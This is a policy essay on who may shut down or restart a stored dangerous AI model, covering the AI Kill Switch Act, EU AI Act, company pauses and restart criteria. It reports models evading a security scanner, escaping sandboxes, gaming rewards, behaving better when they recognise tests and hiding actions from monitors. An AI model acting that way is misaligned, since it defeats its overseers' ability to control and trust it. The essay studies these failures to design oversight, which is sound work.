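If Anthropic's account of the June episode is right, defenders lost a useful tool for 19 days with very little gain in safety. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that such restrictions create an imbalance because policy binds only defenders. In their letter, the specialists don't name an attack that succeeded because Fable 5 was unavailable, so the extent of the harm is unknown. The harm would be greater if the suspended model were far better than the alternatives, but such a model would probably also be more dangerous.

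Some invented numbers help to show how much depends on the emergency. Suppose a restart would save an expected 500 lives compared with using the tools already available, and that losing control of the model would cost a million. The restart saves more lives than it risks only if the chance of losing control is below:

500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If the restart would save 50,000 lives, the highest acceptable chance of losing control of the model rises to 1 in 20. Nobody can currently estimate that chance for a new model precisely enough to tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 200, so a custodian has good reason to refuse in the smaller emergency. In the larger one, refusing needs as much justification as restarting, because being unsure that the model is safe is a poor reason to refuse if the risk is clearly below 1 in 20.

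Custodians have an option between refusing and reconnecting the model. They could run it in isolation, give it a copy of the software under attack, and carry its proposed repair out by hand after engineers have checked it. This approach would be slower, and it wouldn't work against an attacker who changes tactics every few minutes. A model trying to cause harm might also hide a new flaw in the repair. But for a known flaw in a known program, defenders could get much of the benefit without connecting the model to anything.

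## Who can order a shutdown, and who can order a restart?

In an emergency, the custodian of a stored model may not be the person entitled to decide whether to run it. For most AI systems, no law specifies who is. The fullest treatment of the subject is *The Law of Stop*, a paper by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The paper is mainly about stopping systems that are running, but its questions also apply to restarts.

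There is no known restart to study, so the evidence comes from the text of laws and bills, companies' accounts of their own procedures, Perez's study of AI systems that caused harm, and older rules for railways, refineries and aircraft.

### Four questions

A kill switch does nothing until somebody with the right to use it decides to, so Perez treats stopping a machine as a job for institutions as well as engineers. He asks four questions about any arrangement for doing it:

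- what is it technically possible to stop?
- who may stop it?
- what evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
- whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

People who have the means and the right to stop something may still not do it. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and anyone can see when a rider is in trouble. But when a man was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

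An AI agent is harder to stop because different companies may control the model, the program that runs it and the accounts it uses. Each can stop part of the activity, but often none can stop all of it. The same division makes a stored model easier to keep offline, because a restart needs the weights, the decryption key, the software and a suitable server, and whoever controls any one of them can refuse. If there is only one copy, blocking a restart should be easier than stopping an agent that is already running. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. This could block stolen copies too, but only if countries made sure that all the most advanced chips had the mechanism.

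The person who first sees a danger often has no authority to stop the machine. Under US workplace rules, qualified operators carry out a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, while an ordinary worker who notices a deadly hazard may only refuse to work. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California authorized every refinery employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge to order one. A similar rule would suit an AI laboratory, where a junior engineer may be the first to read an alarming log. It would be a bad rule for restarts, because a mistaken restart usually does more harm than a mistaken shutdown.

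Whoever receives an order also has to know it is genuine. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A custodian who obeyed a forged restart order could do far more damage than that agent did.

Aviation regulators act quickly, on incomplete evidence. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the type's second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Lifting the order took 20 months and required much more proof. Custodians also need a rule for when they hear nothing. Victorian railway crews warned approaching trains by clipping small explosive charges to the rail. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over one had to stop, and to assume danger if no further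 signal followed. The equivalent rule for a stored model is that it stays off if the people responsible can't be reached.

It is easy to overlook what the person ordering a shutdown or restart needs to know. One night in July 2013, firefighters in Quebec dealt with a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters knew about fires, but the decision also needed somebody who knew how many hand brakes were on. Anyone deciding whether to restart an AI model needs to understand its weights, which the developer's engineers know best, and what the model did, which the victims may know best. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped the July 2026 attack without knowing where it came from.

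### What stopped AI systems that caused harm

Perez tested his ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. He took its May 2026 contents, set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions, and studied the remaining 1,400. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read every incident and record what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. He excluded the incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

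In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Built-in technical mechanisms accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Institutions decided the other 209: a company withdrew its product, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off, or a court or government agency issued an order.

Perez also found that when a stop had been possible but nobody had provided for one, the missing element was usually authority. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was often a practical way to intervene, but nobody clearly had the right to use it. But among agentic systems, the technical means were missing in 30 cases and the authority in 5.

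The finding about agents is weaker than it looks. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic, so those 35 cases may be weak evidence about language models with access to a command line. The two coders also agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60 percent. On a standard scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feasibility score was 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, but he had already seen the disagreements in a sample of 200 incidents when he wrote the rules.

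The database also contains only incidents that became public. If a company noticed a fault and quietly switched its system off before anyone was hurt, the case probably isn't there, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops may well be below 80 percent. Still, most of the recorded stops depended on somebody having the authority to order them and choosing to use it. Perez asked only about the stops, so the study doesn't show who let the stopped systems run again.

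### What the laws say

Perez then examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven require anyone to stop a system. None fully specifies how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The EU's AI Act is among the more specific laws. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves them in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to suspend use if they have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order someone to press the button, on what evidence, or what has to happen before operation resumes.

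Both articles are also poorly suited to a dangerous model in a laboratory. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on its intended use, such as screening job applicants, and a frontier model may be dangerous for unrelated reasons. Article 93 fits better, because it lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But a recall takes a model off the market, and the company could still run it internally.

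Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI services only when a government agency requests one. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy under the developer's control. The requirement wouldn't have covered stolen or published copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

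According to Perez, no American law written for AI lets officials halt a running system, so they improvise. In June 2026, officials used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest because the government asked it to, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

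These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down completely. The Secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives officials no direct access to a company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

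The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, so it couldn't respond to an order by destroying the model. Somebody would have to store the model, possibly for years.

The bill has rules for challenging an order but none for ending one. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order stays in force. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. If the company's engineers repaired the model in the fourth month after the order, both deadlines would have passed, and the company would depend on the Secretary to lift the order. A Secretary under pressure could also lift an order the next morning without publishing a reason, which is at least as serious a problem. The bill requires a report to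 Congress when the Secretary issues an order, but not when the Secretary withdraws one. A company that shut its model down voluntarily could restart it without asking anyone.

Several dangerous models would also fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the model chiefly responsible was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill describes such testing as taking place "in a controlled environment", but the unreleased model would still fall outside the bill. If the revenue rule refers to a particular model rather than a line of products, it would also exempt a model in its first year of sale, as it would have exempted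 Fable 5 in June. The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill lets the department update the definitions by rule.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took office in January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, also supports requiring developers to keep a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

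Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against an intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. He is probably right about speed, because the Secretary has to consult two other officials while the attack continues. But speed is a much weaker objection to a rule for restarts, because a stored model isn't doing anything and can usually wait while officials read the evidence.

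A newer bill comes closer to such a rule. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before their first release and again before companies deploy them after a substantial modification. This would presumably include a withdrawn model that engineers had repaired. The review could last 30 days and be extended by another 30, and companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. However, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a company could deploy the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model stays off if the government doesn't respond, which is a safer default for a model that has already caused serious harm.

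### What the companies have arranged

In most cases, the developer decides whether to shut down or restart an AI, and will until a law changes this. Perez finds that no leading developer's published safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Some companies have internal procedures for this, but they can change them whenever they like.

OpenAI revised its procedure after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

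Staff now have to decide to let the agents carry on, which is an improvement on June 2026, when they had to decide to stop them and didn't. The rule wouldn't help if staff made the same misjudgement and declared a real alert false. Thirty minutes is also long enough for someone to copy a large model over a fast connection. Axios describes no corresponding rule about who may let paused agents continue, and a tired team in the middle of the night may find that decision more tempting.

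Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors detect sabotage. It tested them on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only 8. These attacks were specially designed, so the monitors could do better at catching ordinary misbehavior. Still, someone with clear authority to stop a model may never learn that there is a reason to stop it.

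Somani, Friedman and colleagues identified many of these weaknesses a year earlier in a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They found that the companies' frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write and regularly rehearse escalation protocols, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also said governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, and should protect employees who disclose risks.

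OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the thresholds in the Kill Switch Act are partial answers to this. The recommendations cover detecting, escalating and containing an incident, but not what happens to the contained model afterwards. A company could also rehearse that next stage. In one exercise, a senior executive might demand the model back during a simulated cyberattack, and staff would have to work out whether the executive has the authority and, if not, how to refuse.

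### Matching the response to the danger

Some incidents don't require a decision by a cabinet secretary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of severity and matches measures to each. It separates hostile AI, which works against the people trying to contain it, from accidents, such as trading agents that react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene.

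| Class | Against a hostile AI | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI sent against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an internationally coordinated response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks, controls on computing power |
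| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of infrastructure links between them |

The distinction between hostile AI and accidents also affects restarts. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and allow a quick reset, like stock market trading halts. A quick reset is reasonable after an accident because the trouble ends when the systems stop interacting. A hostile AI may have left dormant copies elsewhere, or may persuade people to relax the restrictions, so he wants the threat eliminated before anyone lifts the containment.

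His framework is preliminary and does not cover how to detect an incident or tell which kind it is. Someone storing a model may not know whether it was hostile or merely badly configured, and until they do, the slower rule for hostile AI is better.

Taking one model's storage offline would fall into class 0, which a developer can usually manage by itself. The developer may not be able to manage the restart alone, because the model could then cause a class 1 or class 2 incident, which would mostly harm other people. Who decides on a restart should therefore depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is, however easy the shutdown was.

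### Four candidates for the power to restart

A model's developer, a regulator, a court or an international body could hold the power to restart it. The ratings below are rough judgements, based partly on how similar institutions have behaved in other fields.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours | Knows the model best | Severe, because it profits from a restart | Weak, because outsiders may never hear of the decision |
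| Regulator | Days to stop, often months to reopen | Good if it has its own testers and access to the model | Moderate, because the government may want to use the model | Fairly strong, through courts and the legislature |
| Court | Days to years | Mostly borrowed from expert witnesses | Slight | Strong, with published reasons and appeals |
| International body | Probably slowest | Potentially broad | Depends on which members hold such models | Weak unless governments can enforce its decisions |

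The developer should keep the power to stop its own model, since nobody else can act as fast. It has a much weaker claim to decide alone on a restart, because it would get the revenue while outsiders bore most of the risk. If it restarts the model in secret and nothing goes wrong, it also learns that it can do the same again. For a model that could at worst give wrong answers for a few hours, requiring outside approval would be a waste of time.

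The FAA is the most encouraging precedent for a regulator. It could both ground the 737 MAX and lift the grounding, and it set no return date. It required software changes, new pilot training and a formal list of corrections for each aircraft before its next flight. But it was the last of the main aviation regulators to ground the plane, two days after China, and faults in its own certification process were part of the problem. A regulator that has already approved a model may be slow to admit it was wrong.

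Regulators' powers also vary. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order by itself when a lawsuit would take too long, but the order lasts at most 60 days. An expiry date protects a company against officials who forget about the order or act out of spite. For a dangerous model, though, automatic expiry would mean a restart that nobody had approved. A fixed date for reviewing the order would protect the company nearly as well, and the model would stay off until somebody decided otherwise.

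Courts are better at checking these decisions than at making them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another with much the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt. So a court can order what amounts to a restart, but a determined regulator can undo it. The judge's reasoning would be dangerous if applied to AI, where officials may have to act against a whole family of models before they know which ones share the fault.

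Courts also depend on somebody bringing a case. A company that wants its model back will sue, and it can afford good lawyers. The people the model might harm can hardly sue to keep it off, because they don't yet know it might harm them. Unless a regulator or public advocate represents them, a court will hear mainly from the side that wants the restart.

An international body would have the best claim to decide on a restart that could harm people in many countries. The body that scientists proposed in their October 2026 letter would set standards and record failures, but it would not issue orders. The World Health Assembly's record with smallpox suggests that even a body with more authority would struggle to overrule the countries that hold the dangerous material. The Assembly's deliberations also took decades. Slowness is partly an advantage for a restart, because nobody could rush the body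 into approving one, but it would make the body useless in a cyberattack that lasts a weekend. An international body could still require governments to notify one another before a restart.

The most workable arrangement is probably to let either the developer or the regulator stop a highly dangerous model, but require both to agree before it runs again. Courts could review the decision afterwards. Guillotine has a similar rule, under which tightening isolation takes fewer administrators than loosening it, but here the decision-makers would answer to different institutions. The developer knows the model, and the regulator has no revenue at stake.

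The Kill Switch Act relies on CISA, whose main job is to defend American networks. In a serious cyberattack, its officials would be under more pressure than almost anyone to use whatever might help, including a model they had ordered a company to shut down. The military and the intelligence agencies would face the same pressure. An emergency restart should therefore also require approval from someone who isn't responsible for fighting the attack, and the government would have to appoint that person before the attack began.

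## What should have to be shown before a restart?

Whoever approves a restart needs evidence, and someone has to decide beforehand how much is enough. No restart from offline storage is known, so the closest cases are the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when the companies stopped training, testing or using some of their models, changed their safeguards and then resumed. A nuclear reactor and an airliner are also useful comparisons, because their operators needed someone else's permission before operating them again.

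### OpenAI's restarts

The first restart involved a model that OpenAI built to work on a single problem for a very long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model began to work around its restrictions while employees were using it under monitoring. In one task, it split an access key in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

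OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Replaying known failures is a sensible test, though OpenAI concedes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the old behavior. One of the misses it rated as low severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no harm only because it timed out. The company mentions no outside reviewer, who might have rated that miss differently.

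The second restart followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff then reviewed each affected research job to decide whether it could safely resume, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, saying it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked.

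That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It gives good test results for the model Astra, but doesn't explain what the smaller runs had shown or how much evidence would have been enough for a restart.

About three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model in training reached the live internet and used the domain name system to send questions to a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, according to which the run relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false. The second held for this run, but the logs showed other connections whose severity the monitor had underrated.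 A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and it took roughly two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models for 11 days, ending on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the terms on 23 October. It had barred internet access from the training environment, and teams of AI agents had tried to break out of it. They escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through software flaws and configuration mistakes. The company says it fixed these and improved its shutdown systems. It also says it found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether an agent could find one with more effort. Zinner reports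 that OpenAI chose not to resume training the model that had got out and planned a new run instead.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get it.

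No outside body is known to have checked whether OpenAI met its conditions on 28 August or 1 October. METR and Redwood Research examined its monitoring and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

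### Anthropic's restarts

Anthropic also decided for itself when to resume. After its models breached three companies in misconfigured tests, it stopped outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the terms on which partners could start again. By default, tests must run without internet access, and partners must verify this before each test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, check that the task can be solved, and monitor the run in real time.

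Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed with a new automatic detector, but some tasks remained off until a person had reviewed them. The company planned an independent review of the incidents by METR, but didn't make resuming training conditional on it. NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company set stricter terms in October, removing live internet access from all internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably detect such behavior.

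| What stopped | When it resumed | Published condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Some weeks before 20 July | Safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior in replays, and OpenAI judged the misses low-severity |
| OpenAI's largest training run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | 1 October | Internet barred, known flaws fixed, better monitoring and shutdown |
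| Cybersecurity tests of unreleased Anthropic models | By 31 August | Sealed test environments, live monitoring |
| Anthropic's riskier training | Mostly by 31 August | New detector, with manual review of some tasks |

In a less publicised but more thorough stop in April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month because flawed ones were rewarding models for cheating. Staff flagged more than a tenth of the tasks, and each repaired task had to pass a new review before reuse. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

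Not every delay is a response to danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the first phase of training for new models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any incident.

### When the operator could not clear itself

In February 2002 the utility FirstEnergy shut down its Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio for refuelling. The next month, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. In one spot, only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the coolant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting, and in August it issued a restart checklist. The company had to:

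- find the cause of the damage, and explain why its own staff had missed it for years;
- replace the lid and check other equipment for similar damage;
- repair its programmes for finding leaks and correcting known problems;
- show that managers and operators had changed how they worked;
- show that the plant and its crew were ready.

The list grew during the shutdown. Engineers realised, for instance, that debris could damage pumps the plant would need in an emergency. In autumn 2003 the company checked for leaks by using heat from the coolant pumps to bring the reactor to its normal temperature and pressure, without starting a chain reaction. An NRC inspection that December found weaknesses in how the operators worked, which delayed the restart again. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the shutdown, and required yearly outside assessments for the next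 five years.

In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but they agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they did so in large part to save FirstEnergy money.

The FAA ended its 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. The grounding followed two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA required new software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and never pushes harder than a pilot can pull back. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, train pilots in a simulator, and fly each stored aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA stopped letting Boeing certify new MAX aircraft on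 its behalf and inspected each one itself. Regulators elsewhere decided separately, and Europe's took two months longer.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The 2020 approval to resume flights covered the flight controls and how pilots used them, so it could not guarantee against a factory mistake. A restart approval for an AI model would likewise cover only the problems that had been examined.

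Comparing only the durations, 11 days and 20 months, would be unfair because OpenAI was resuming laboratory work, not putting passengers back on an aircraft. The more important difference is that the NRC and the FAA could see the evidence before the restart and refuse to allow it, whereas OpenAI published its terms three weeks after it had resumed.

### Evidence that requires running the model

Evidence of this kind is usually organised into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for frontier AI. In guidelines published on 29 September, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian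 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Developers should bear this burden of proof. But InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for the measure it wants to use.

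FirstEnergy could look for leaks without starting a chain reaction, but nobody can find out how an AI model behaves without running it. The tests needed for the safety case can therefore cause the accident it is supposed to rule out.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it. OpenAI set traps for its models in simulated hacking tasks, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at spotting traps, and OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal that its models had faults as severe as the ones behind its 2026 incidents.

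Suppose custodians want to be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 2,000 runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests would be (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 6,000.

The custodians would need about 6,000 tests without a single failure to claim a failure rate below about 1 in 2,000. If the model recognises nine in ten of them as tests and behaves its best in those, only 600 are informative, and the custodians can claim only a rate below about 1 in 200. Even that figure is a guess, because they don't know how many tests the model recognised.

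Developers have some partial remedies. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often a model notices that it is being tested, and stopping the process if this happens too often. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that misleads them. Tests built from real work are probably harder to recognise. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

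Investigators can also test a suspected cause on a different model. Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed to its incidents, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. The result supports the suspected cause, and no one had to run the models that did the damage to get it, but it can't show that a repair to those models has worked.

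### Restarting in stages

Custodians can't get all the evidence in advance, so they should give a model a little more freedom at a time, and only after the previous stage has gone well. Perez points out that Fable 5 returned in stages that depended on evidence. A model in offline storage could return in four stages.

| Stage | What people can learn | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the weights without running them | Whether the file is the right one, complete and unaltered | A wrong checksum or a gap in the custody record |
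| Isolated running for named tests | Whether the old fault returns, and whether the container holds | An attempt to get out, a monitor that stops working, or signs that the model is behaving differently because it recognises tests |
| Limited use | How the model handles real work for a few named users | Any action outside the stated task, or the end date |
| Full service | Which rare failures appear only with many users | A return of the old fault, or a new one as serious |

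The first stage is short. Engineers can compare the weights with an earlier checkpoint to see which parts changed, and search the accompanying code for hidden instructions. But to understand what the weights do, researchers mostly have to run the model and observe it.

Before the dangerous model runs in isolation, a weaker one should spend some time trying to escape from the same container. If it succeeds, staff will have found a flaw before the dangerous model had a chance to use it. The approval should then list the tests, how many times staff may run each one, and who may read the results.

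Custodians are most likely to become careless during limited use, because the model is finally doing something useful. When the monitor on OpenAI's long-horizon model pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, but when a model has already caused serious harm, someone who isn't waiting for the result should decide.

If a stopping rule is triggered, the model should go back into offline storage, and continuing should require a new approval. The rule has to exist before the stage begins, because staff who write it afterwards will be tempted to decide that the warning was false, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did.

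### The restart file

Before each stage that runs the model, the people requesting that stage should complete a file with seven entries. Davis-Besse's checklist is the closest precedent, although it has no entry for alternatives.

1. **Cause found.** Investigators can make the fault appear and disappear by changing what they believe caused it. They can also explain why nobody noticed it earlier.
2. **Fix tested.** People who didn't make the repair have tried to bring the old behavior back, and the file says how often they tried and how often they succeeded. If the repair involved further training, the weights have changed, so earlier test results may no longer apply.
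3. **Containment verified.** Staff have attacked the container and have triggered the shutdown for real. OpenAI's automatic stop existed in September, and it failed the first time it is known to have mattered.
4. **Purpose and duration limited.** The file names one task, the people who may use the model and the hour at which it goes off. An extension requires a new file, so that a summer's emergency doesn't turn into more than a year of operation, as it did at Oi.
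5. **Alternatives considered.** Somebody has tried the models already in service on the actual problem. An earlier checkpoint may also do. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from a version that had not learned to.
6. **Independent review.** Reviewers from outside the company see the evidence before the decision, and may say publicly what they weren't allowed to see. METR and Redwood had to let OpenAI redact their summary and could not disclose those redactions themselves.
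7. **A way to stop again.** A named person on site can cut the power without asking anyone, and the file says how staff will return the weights to storage and account for every working copy.

In an emergency, some entries may have to remain incomplete. A custodian could reasonably approve isolated running before investigators have confirmed the cause or anyone has tested a repair, because the container protects outsiders. OpenAI takes a similar approach to training, relying more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while a model's alignment is uncertain. Nobody should connect a model to other people's systems until the cause is confirmed and a repair has been tested. The entries for containment, the time limit and the means of stopping must be complete before any restart, because without them even a small one could become open-ended.

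### An invented emergency

The following case is invented. In March, a developer put a model into offline storage after it broke out of a test and into a supplier's network. In November, malicious software spreads through a program that hospitals in four countries use to manage their laboratories. Surgeons postpone operations because they can't get blood results. The health ministry knows the stored model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and asks the developer to connect it to the hospitals' networks to track down the malicious software.

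The file's entries on the cause of the fault and its repair are weak. Investigators think that training tasks rewarded the model for cheating, and they have reproduced the fault in a smaller model, but they haven't confirmed this explanation for the stored one. Nobody has tested a repair. The developer and the regulator therefore refuse to connect the model to anything.

They then consider running it in isolation, with a copy of the laboratory program and 48 hours to find the flaw. Engineers have already spent ten hours on the problem with three commercially available models. One narrowed the search to a single component but did not find the flaw. If it had, the request would have ended. A weaker model has failed to escape from the container, and staff have practised cutting the power during a run.

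Two reviewers from a national testing institute, whom the government appointed in the spring, spend six hours on the file. They notice that a maintenance laptop in the test room has a wireless card, and have the laptop taken away. The official who must approve emergency restarts, and who has no part in fighting the attack, then signs the approval, and one of the reviewers sits next to the power switch.

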